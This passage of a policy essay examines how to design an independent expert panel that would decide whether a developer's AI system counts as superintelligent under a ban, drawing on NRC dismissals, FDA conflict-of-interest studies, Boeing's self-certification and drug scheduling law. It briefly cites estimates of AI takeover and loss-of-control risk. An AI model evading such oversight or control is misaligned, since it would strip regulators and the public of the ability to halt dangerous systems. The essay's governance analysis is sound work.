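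That September, two of the three remaining commissioners told senators that they too might be fired. Matthew Marzano testified that the commission would not license a reactor that failed its safety standards, but that losing his job over such a decision was a "possibility" (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). His colleague Bradley Crowell said in May that commissioners now think twice before they speak "for fear of being fired", and that this also affects the staff (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026, transcript).

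Other evidence suggests that members can still exercise independent judgment. Ho Nieh, the new chairman, told the same committee that members are responsible for their own votes and that his staff are not shy about disagreeing. David Wright, chairman in 2025, said that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the commission to "rubber-stamp" reactors that other departments approved, and that he had refused. Marzano objected in a written vote to letting power plants run their own security drills, and he was still in office at the May hearing.

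The commission has changed. It approved one reactor permit nine months early and is rewriting 47 regulations, according to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). But Congress had already told it to work faster in a bipartisan 2024 law, and the commission has lost more than 500 employees. Nobody can separate the effect of Hanson's dismissal from the effects of that law and those departures. Crowell's testimony is good evidence of fear, but it does not show that anyone changed a safety decision.

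Even supporters of nuclear power disliked the dismissal. The American Nuclear Society (2025) warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Utility Dive reports that the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, had found that a full commission works nearly twice as efficiently as one with three members. Northgate might likewise prefer a strict but predictable regulator to one whose members could be dismissed at any time.

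### Terms, nominations and money

Fixed, staggered terms limit how many panellists one president can appoint, unless he fires the others. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post hours after the bureau reported weak job growth, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Terms are still useful because a panellist who can't be reappointed has no reason to seek reappointment by pleasing the president. One long, non-renewable term is therefore better than two short ones.

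Scientific academies could nominate the members. Congress already asks presidents to give "due consideration" to the National Academy of Sciences' suggestions for the National Science Board, which oversees a research agency. A rule that forced a president to choose from the academy's list might violate his constitutional power to appoint. Requiring the Senate's consent is legally safer, and it gives a president less to gain from dismissing a member. The White House first chose a partisan critic of the bureau to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when his support in the Senate looked doubtful.

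Independent funding is a weaker safeguard when someone has to request the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to ask for the next instalment. An AI panel should receive its money without anyone having to request it, perhaps from fees on large training runs.

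### Publishing findings and explaining overrides

Publication is probably the best substitute for removal protection, and one of the easiest to adopt. The statute could fix the date of the panel's report and require the panel to release it to Congress and the public when the Secretary receives it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A president could still fire the panellists afterwards, but the report would already be public, as McEntarfer's figures were when Trump fired her. Publication would not stop a panellist from softening her estimate beforehand for fear of dismissal, although the first-round estimates described earlier would make a sudden change easier to spot.

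A law that requires a president to explain a dismissal needs a consequence for breaking it. A 2022 law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge found the firings unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and fire them again 30 days later.

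Requiring reasons for overriding the finding would be better than requiring them for firing the people who made it. If the panel reported a probability above the statutory threshold, the Secretary could not approve N5 until she had published her reasons and answered the panel's. The duty should fall on her because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. A court could then set aside an approval that ignored the evidence.

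This works best under licensing. N5 would already be off, so the panel would not need the power to halt it, and Congress would have a better argument for protecting the panel's members from dismissal.

### Quorums, courts and states

The Congressional Research Service lists other options for Congress, including a minimum number of members present and a requirement of more than a simple majority. Such rules protect a licensing system but undermine a designation system, because dismissals can leave a commission unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after the president fired one of its members. Suppose a five-seat commission needs four votes to approve a system. If the president fires the two members from the opposing party, the remaining three can't approve anything, and N5 stays off until the Senate confirms someone new. But if the commission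 needed four votes to designate N5 as superintelligent, the same two dismissals would leave N5 running.

Judges are the only federal decision-makers whom no president can fire, but they can rule only when someone brings them a case. Private citizens would struggle to show the particular injury that federal courts require. States can show injury more easily, as Massachusetts did when it sued over greenhouse gases, so Congress could let state attorneys general sue to enforce the ban.

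A state could also run its own panel. The president couldn't dismiss the members of a California panel, though the governor might. But Northgate could respond by moving its training to Texas, and Congress could override the state's law. Congress might divide authority as it does in nuclear regulation, where many states license hospitals and factories to use radioactive materials but only the federal commission may license a power reactor.

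### The EU and British bodies

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, in the department that also promotes Europe's digital industry. EU treaties forbid national governments to instruct the commissioners, so the French government could not order the office to clear a French model. The office has much less protection from the Commission's own leaders, who make the formal decisions and can reassign its managers. The experts on the scientific panel also depend on the Commission, which decides whether to renew their 24-month terms. EU law gives far more protection to members of the European Central Bank's executive board. They serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early.

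Britain's AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute establishes it, so ministers can change its budget or purpose without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff have ordinary civil-service protection, which is adequate for research but weak for people who could close a company by finding that its system is superintelligent.

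Parliament could protect the decision-makers from dismissal more easily than Congress could, because Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, and the same rule would suit an AI panel.

### Does legal independence change behaviour?

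For a while, custom can protect officials from dismissal as well as a statute does. Gorsuch points out that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission never had written removal protection, yet presidents and courts generally treated them as if they did. Even statutory protection may not be enough to shield officials from political pressure. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve under President Nixon, could be removed only for cause. Nixon still pressed him for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election and got it, though economists disagree about how much the pressure mattered.

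Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence on whether legal independence leads to independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legally independent central banks were associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments often replaced the bank's governor, regardless of the bank's legal independence. Martino Maggetti concluded from a 2007 study of European regulators that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later found that legal protection did affect how often agency heads left early.

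These studies measured inflation, reputation and turnover, but none tested whether protected scientists report more accurate findings. Turnover is still easy to count, and if a president replaced four of the nine panellists in the months before N5's review, a judge would have good reason to give the panel's finding less weight.

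## Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A panellist whom no president can dismiss may still own shares in Northgate or hope to work there, and this conflict of interest could affect her judgment of N5. Regulatory capture is a broader problem in which a regulator drifts, over many decisions, towards serving the companies it regulates or another organised group.

### What counts as capture

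The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies have a lot to gain or lose from a rule, so they spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to resist. Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

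A decision can please a company without being the result of capture, so this theory is easy to apply too freely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that the industry intended to change the policy and acted to do so, and show that the policy moved away from the public interest as a result. If the panel cleared N5, Northgate's satisfaction would not prove capture, because N5 might not meet the legal description. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having.

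### How a finding becomes biased

An evaluator that depends on Northgate's fees has a reason to please Northgate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess the banks' own mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

An official who used to be an engineer at Northgate may trust her old colleagues too much, and one who wants to work there may avoid offending the company. The evidence on future jobs is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government securities lawyers who later joined law firms had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skill.

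An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still need its model, records and staff. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An evaluator in that position may soften a report to protect its future access.

Regulators can come to think like an industry without being rewarded for it, so disclosure forms would not reveal the influence. The law professor James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this "cultural capture" and suggests that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they admire, identify with or meet socially.

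### Why AI is a hard case

Most people learn to judge frontier models by building them at one of the few companies that do so. Those companies often pay partly in shares, so a researcher who left years ago may still lose a lot of money if a regulator halts her former employer's best model. University researchers may depend on the same companies for grants or computing power.

CAISI's short history shows how hard it is to find a leader without ties to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who led its predecessor under President Biden, later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction,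 according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Burns's recent employment raised a reasonable concern about a conflict of interest. But the administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the company's hiring of former Biden officials may have contributed. Without a published rule on which ties disqualify a candidate, outsiders can't tell whether the department was preventing bias or punishing Anthropic.

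Government officials also take positions at AI companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, designed and ran CAISI's tests of leading companies' models. Financial News (2026) reports that he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 while remaining a technical adviser to a safety office in the Commerce Department, and notes suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence policy. He now helps oversee safety at OpenAI, whose models the government tests with methods he helped design.

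Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and he had previously worked at OpenAI. The EU's AI Act is stricter about its scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of any AI provider and publish a declaration of their interests. Such independence is easier to require when most of the members are academics and their alerts don't stop anything. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on had no published conflict-of-interest rule.

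An honest panel may also have little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it attributes to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Strict ethics rules for a panel of nine specialists would not have changed that, but a statute requiring the Secretary to publish signed reasons might have.

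### The opposite charge

Northgate's lawyers may object that the panel consists of people who want to halt AI whatever the tests show, and they could cite Christiano as an example. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that AI companies should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". Other critics could say that his board seat makes him too close to OpenAI.

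The same funding can prompt both accusations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior Biden adviser and staff he recruited had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. It says the staff pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people see these ties as a safety movement placing its members in government, and others as a company gaining an advantage over its competitors. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the funding alone does not prove either accusation.

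Stigler's reasoning applies to campaigners, because a small group that cares intensely about a halt can organise more easily than millions of users who would each lose a useful product. But American law treats a strong opinion as a less serious conflict of interest than a financial stake. General views about policy don't normally disqualify an official. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), however, the Supreme Court held that a board of independent optometrists could not decide whether rivals who worked for a chain of shops should lose their licences, because its members might gain the rivals' business.

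Prejudging a particular case disqualifies an official from deciding it. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a chain of finishing schools because the commission's chairman had criticised the schools' kind of advertising in a speech while the case was pending. A panellist who has argued for years that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore still serve, but she should not help decide whether a particular system is superintelligent if she has already declared that it is.

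Before any testing, the appointing official could ask every candidate which results would persuade her to clear N5 and which would persuade her to halt it. A candidate who can't name at least one result of each kind should not serve, whether she comes from an AI company or a campaign against one.

### Money and votes on drug committees

The FDA's advisory committees provide the best evidence on whether financial ties affect experts' votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of supporting the drug, a member with such a tie would have a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for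 that company alone had 4.97 times the odds, equivalent to an 83% chance in the same example. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with none.

These are correlations, and companies may choose advisers who already like their products. About half of the FDA advisory committee meetings had at least one member with a financial conflict, most often from consulting, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016).

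*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an earlier study from the consumer group Public Citizen, found a smaller effect in 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. Excluding voters with conflicts would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but would not have changed any outcome. Members with ties to a competitor were slightly more likely to support the drug. Self-interest would predict the opposite, so a shared outlook may explain it better, though Pham-Kanter's larger sample did not show this pattern.

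Conflicts of interest can still decide close votes. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers that had raised safety concerns. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. In 2011 another committee voted 15–11 to keep two contraceptive pills on the market. At least four members of the majority had ties to the manufacturer, and without those four votes the result would have been a tie.

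In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts of interest were linked to how members voted. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour.

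Giving seats to ordinary people doesn't eliminate conflicts of interest either. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group's funders included the maker of the drug under review. If Congress gave civil society two seats on the AI panel, it would need to know who funded those members' organisations.

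Choosing experts with ties to several AI companies, so that their interests cancel out, would be risky under a ban, even though Pham-Kanter's results might suggest it. When the FDA rejects a drug, the maker's competitors usually gain customers. A finding that N5 is superintelligent might help Northgate's competitors for a few months, but they would expect their own next models to be found superintelligent too. An expert with shares in all of these companies would have a strong reason to clear N5.

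### Boeing staff who checked Boeing's aircraft

For more than fifty years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees check aircraft on its behalf because it can't hire enough people who understand every system. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing appointed and paid about 1,500 employees to do these checks, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a staff of 45, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

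The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he found "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test result and was not required to. One of Boeing's representatives raised concerns about MCAS internally in 2016, but they never reached the FAA. The representatives dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers, partly to spare the engineers too many questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure".

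The committee called this regulatory capture. The evidence for it is strong but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Boeing withheld important information, and FAA managers sided with the company against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on another model. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An agency with too few engineers could misunderstand such assessments without favouring anyone. American airlines also had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so if this was capture, it was probably weak capture.

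An AI agency would be tempted to delegate for the same reasons, since Northgate's engineers know N5 better than anyone. If the agency must rely on them, they should be able to contact its testers directly, without going through a manager. The agency should also run any test itself that could decide whether N5 meets the legal description. The FAA at first kept control of some of the safety documents on MCAS, but handed it to Boeing as the project went on.

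The FAA has since found a sensible way to check a company's own inspectors. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. It stopped alternating in July 2026 because eight months of results had been comparable, according to FAA (2026). But Boeing builds hundreds of nearly identical aircraft a year. A developer that trains four major models a year would give an AI agency far fewer results to compare, and each model would be new.

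### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and helps outsiders judge a finding, but it does little to remove the conflicts. Public Citizen's researchers found that after the FDA asked committee members for more detail in 2002, the members supplied it almost every time, but the rates of conflicts and recusals hardly changed. Disclosure may even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people who advised others on the value of a jar of coins gave more biased advice when they had to disclose that they profited from high guesses.

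Recusal keeps a biased member from voting, but it can also deprive a panel of the only person who understands the subject. The FDA once reviewed a diabetes drug's effects on the heart without a cardiologist, partly because the only cardiologist on the committee had a conflict of interest. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, critics inside and outside the agency have warned that strict rules can weaken its decisions. A panel deciding whether an AI system is superintelligent could let a conflicted specialist answer questions in public but not vote. The FDA's record with conflicted speakers suggests that the panel should also hear from someone with the opposite interest.

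Panellists with shares could sell them before they serve. Ian Hogarth, an investor who led the British government's AI taskforce, agreed in 2023 to sell his holdings in companies that build the largest models. Selling is harder for a former employee whose shares have no public market. The government might have to let her place them with a trustee who sells at the first opportunity, and she would still have a conflict until the sale.

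Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest over future jobs. Federal law restricts former officials from lobbying their old agencies, but it generally lets them work for the companies they regulated. Congress could bar panellists from working for any frontier developer for two years after they leave, and pay them in the meantime. At $1 million a year each, nine panellists would cost $18 million, which is very little compared with the value of N5. A two-year gap *before* service would be much more damaging, because at the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold while the expert was away from the industry.

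### Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). TechCrunch rightly doubted that this condition would prevent payment from influencing the evaluation. A company could not cut an evaluator's fee after a harsh report, but it could hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, even though their fees did not depend on the rating.

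Anthropic's June framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will demand the least of them. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. It also raises the possibility that agencies could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence, which could include disclosing their income, shares, board seats and employment.

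An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to make safeguards against conflicts of interest compulsory. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial, published in 2013, at 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

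The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Measuring smoke is simpler than testing N5, and repeat checks work only when there is a clear right answer. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each will soon evaluate Northgate again, and random assignment cannot give them a different outlook from the people they test. Companies that benefit from choosing their evaluators will also resist random assignment. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but Congress ultimately required only a study, and regulators never adopted the system.

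### Two sides on one panel

Congress could hold a hearing like Kantrowitz's science court that includes people with each outlook, instead of searching for people who have neither. One team would argue that N5 meets the legal description, and the other would argue that it doesn't. Each would have a reason to find the other team's errors, including those that come from its members' shared outlook.

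Bringing opposed experts together would probably not produce agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to discuss the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. But the discussions showed which future events would change people's minds. For N5, two opposed teams could agree on the tests before anyone ran them, even if they never agreed on the answer.

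### How much bias is worth accepting for expertise

Barring everyone with a tie to an AI company would make the panel more independent but probably less able to judge N5. The table compares the effect of bias with the effect of lost expertise, using the earlier panel of nine members who vote independently and decide by majority. It assumes that N5 meets the description and that bias reduces each member's odds of saying so by the ratios in Pham-Kanter's study.

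| Members of the panel | Chance that each recognises N5 | Chance that the majority does |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with no ties | 70% | 90% |
| Less expert members with no ties | 60% | 73% |
| Specialists with an average tie to Northgate alone | 61% | 75% |
| Specialists who sit on Northgate's advisory board | 32% | 12% |

The figures for drug committees may not apply to AI, where the stakes are larger. But they suggest that an ordinary tie does about as much harm as a moderate loss of expertise, while a close and exclusive tie makes the panel nearly useless. Congress should therefore bar current staff, advisers and shareholders of any frontier developer from voting, without exceptions. It could let a former employee who has sold her shares, or an academic who once received a small grant, vote if she disclosed the tie and few other panel members had similar ties.

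Conflict-of-interest rules can be looser for the people who run the tests than for the panellists who vote. A former Northgate engineer may know better than anyone how to get the best performance from N5, and other testers can repeat her work from the logs, whereas nobody can repeat a panellist's judgment in this way.

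## Drug scheduling as a working model

American drug law already deals with much the same problem that a ban on superintelligence would face with AI systems. New substances keep appearing, and officials have to decide which ones the law forbids, whose evidence to rely on and how fast to act. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 assigns the scientific work to the health department and the rest to the Attorney General, who usually delegates it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

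### Five schedules and eight factors

The Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. A Schedule I drug has a high potential for abuse, has no "currently accepted medical use" and is not accepted as safe even under a doctor's supervision. Nobody may make or possess one outside approved research. Schedule II drugs have the same high potential for abuse, but doctors use them. Schedules III to V hold medicines with progressively less potential for abuse.

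The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists eight factors that officials must consider before placing a drug in a schedule, but it doesn't assign them weights. Some concern the chemical itself, such as its effect on the body, and others concern how people use it, such as the history and scope of its abuse.

The key phrase is "potential for abuse", and the FDA, which does much of the health department's scientific work on scheduling, has never defined it. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) cites a September report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also found that the DEA has no written procedures for scheduling. A system can evidently run for 56 years on an undefined term. But people go to prison because of how that term is applied, and a company with Northgate's lawyers would challenge the missing definition much more forcefully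 than most drug defendants can.

### When the health department's view binds

DEA, the health secretary, or any interested person who files a petition can open a case. DEA gathers data and asks the health department for a written evaluation and a recommended schedule. The evaluation binds DEA on scientific and medical matters. If the health secretary recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, DEA may not control it.

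The health department can block DEA from controlling a drug but can't force it to, because DEA must still decide whether the evidence warrants control. That protects people against unnecessary bans. With superintelligence, failing to identify a superintelligent system is a greater danger than an unnecessary ban, so the law should instead let the scientists block an approval.

According to Marks (2025), Congress bound the Attorney General partly to reassure scientists and doctors, who disliked giving him the final word. Marks argues that agencies and courts have since misallocated the authority Congress divided. In 2024, the Justice Department's lawyers narrowed the rule, concluding that the evaluation binds DEA only until formal proceedings begin, after which DEA owes it "significant deference".

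However, DEA and the health department rarely conflict openly. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that DEA agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a case in which the two disagree may never reach a final decision, as marijuana's has not.

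After the evaluation, DEA proposes a rule, and anyone it would harm can ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge hears witnesses and makes a recommendation, which DEA's head may reject. A federal appeals court can then review the decision but must accept DEA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

Judges have deferred less on what the statute means. When DEA put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I in 1986, it treated the lack of FDA approval as proof that the drug had no accepted medical use. An appeals court rejected that reading in 1987, but DEA applied a different test and returned MDMA to Schedule I within months, so the challenger's victory changed very little.

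### Emergency orders

The DEA can skip the health evaluation when it needs to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It publishes a notice, waits at least 30 days, and may then put the drug in Schedule I for two years, with a one-year extension if permanent proceedings are under way. It must consider only three of the eight factors: the history of abuse, its scope, and the risk to public health. The health department may comment but can't block the order, and no court can review it directly, although the defendants in *Touby* could still contest the order used against them at trial.

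This route is fast. The DEA gave notice on 29 December 2017 that it would ban a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and the ban took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018.

Temporary control can also reach products that nobody has sold yet. In July 2026 DEA gave notice of orders against 7-OH, an opioid-like compound from the kratom plant, and three related chemicals. For one of these, MGM-16, DEA had found no sales, only a website listing it for future sale. Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) quotes DEA's reasoning that leaving MGM-16 out would create a loophole "manufacturers are already poised to exploit". The notice period has some value too, because it gives the public time to respond. DEA proposed a similar ban on two kratom compounds in 2016 and withdrew it after numerous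 comments.

Permanent decisions take much longer. In March 2022, DEA asked the health department to evaluate five designer sedatives. According to the Federal Register, DEA had to extend their temporary ban in July 2025 and published its rule on permanent control in March 2026.

### Near-copies and the fentanyl family

A chemist can avoid a ban on a named drug by changing a few atoms. In 1986 Congress responded with the analogue rule, which treats a near-copy of a Schedule I or II drug as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it. Most courts require prosecutors to show both a "substantially similar" chemical structure and a similar effect. Sellers tried to avoid this rule by labelling their products "bath salts" and "not for human consumption".

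Chemists can disagree about whether two drugs are similar, and a verdict about one near-copy doesn't settle the next case. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the federal analogue law too vague to apply to the stimulant AET, partly because scientists had no agreed way to measure similarity. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a conviction requires the defendant to have known either that the law controlled the substance or which features made it an analogue.

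The 2018 fentanyl order avoided these arguments by defining a class. It covered any chemical that differs from fentanyl only by listed changes to the molecule, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) puts the class at thousands of chemicals, while Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts it at up to 24 million.

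DEA could quickly ban fentanyl-related substances as a class, but it couldn't make the ban permanent, because permanent scheduling ordinarily requires findings about each chemical and nobody knew what most of them do. Congress extended the temporary order on the day it was due to expire in 2020, and several more times after that. In July 2025 Congress added the class to Schedule I by statute, which it could do because it doesn't have to make the findings it requires of DEA.

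The definition may cover harmless chemicals, and it misses dangerous opioids with a different structure. Similarly, a compute threshold for AI models may cover harmless models, and it misses dangerous ones below it.

### Marijuana, 1970 to 2026

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In 1972, campaigners petitioned to move it to a different schedule. The DEA's own judge recommended Schedule II in 1988, but the head of the DEA refused, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 1994. The DEA rejected further petitions in 2016, with the health department's support.

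President Biden asked for another review in October 2022, and on 29 August 2023 the health secretary recommended Schedule III. By then the health department and DEA were using different tests for "currently accepted medical use". DEA's test required, among other things, well-controlled trials showing that the drug worked. The health department asked whether licensed practitioners already used it widely and whether credible science supported at least one use. Marijuana passed the health department's test but failed DEA's. The Justice Department's lawyers decided that DEA's test was too narrow, and in May 2024 the Attorney General proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III.

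The hearing on the proposal stalled in January 2025. The judge retired that August, which left DEA without a judge, according to the Drug Policy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for looser drug laws. In December, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the process as quickly as the law allowed.

The Justice Department then relaxed controls on some marijuana through a provision for imposing them. The Act lets the Attorney General skip both the findings and the health evaluation when a treaty requires the United States to control a drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the department used this power on 23 April 2026 to move state-licensed medical marijuana, and any FDA-approved marijuana products, to Schedule III immediately. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) notes that a federal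 appeals court is considering several challenges to the move.

A new hearing on all other marijuana opened on 29 June. DEA admitted only outside parties understood to oppose the change, according to Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*. That may follow from DEA's regulations, which define an interested person as someone a rule would harm. The opponents then used the GAO report to win a pause on 29 September. Angell's (2026) *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing* reports that in October the judge refused to hear more testimony but allowed more briefs. By 6 November both sides had filed their last briefs and were waiting for his decision, according to Angell's (2026) *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. DEA's leadership can reject whatever he recommends, and the losing side can sue.

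The 2023 dispute was about what the statute's words meant. An AI law could stall similarly if one department tested N5 and another decided what "most cognitive work" covers. That is another reason for the AI law to say whose definition applies.

### Easy to schedule, hard to remove

Critics complain that the system adds drugs readily and almost never removes them. The rules do make adding a drug easier. An emergency order can add one after a review of three factors and 30 days, while removing one takes the full process, in which the health department's only deadline is "a reasonable time". Congress considered bills with a fast way to remove any fentanyl-related substance that proved harmless, but the law it passed doesn't include one. Decisions on exemptions can also be slow. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) examined petitions to use controlled drugs in religious ceremonies and found that one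 had been pending for almost eight years.

DEA does remove drugs from the schedules when a manufacturer has a product to sell and the science is clear. In 2015 it removed naloxegol, a constipation medicine that had been in Schedule II only because chemists can make it from opium compounds. That year Congress also gave DEA 90 days to schedule newly approved medicines, after some had waited months for a schedule before they could go on sale. Patients and researchers who want a drug rescheduled have no such deadline, and they usually have much less money than manufacturers.

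The research complaint is more serious, because Schedule I can perpetuate itself. A drug stays there while it has no accepted medical use, and its legal status makes it slow and expensive to run the studies that might show such a use. From 1968 to 2021, American scientists could legally get marijuana for research from only one domestic source, a farm at the University of Mississippi. The 2025 fentanyl law eased the problem for every Schedule I drug. Scientists who already hold a registration can start certain government-funded or FDA-authorised projects 30 days after notifying DEA. Those already studying a newly banned drug can continue if they apply within 90 days.

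An AI law needs similar provisions from the start. If a halt also stopped the researchers testing N5, nobody could produce the evidence needed to lift the halt. The researchers should be able to continue their tests on isolated computers under the agency's supervision.

### Putting N5 on a schedule

Three classes would probably be enough for AI. Class 1 would hold systems with at least a one-in-twenty chance of being superintelligent, the threshold suggested earlier. Their developers would have to switch them off and lock away the weights. Class 2 would cover systems below that threshold that have a listed dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. Developers could use them only with approved safeguards. Developers of Class 3 systems would register them and report incidents.

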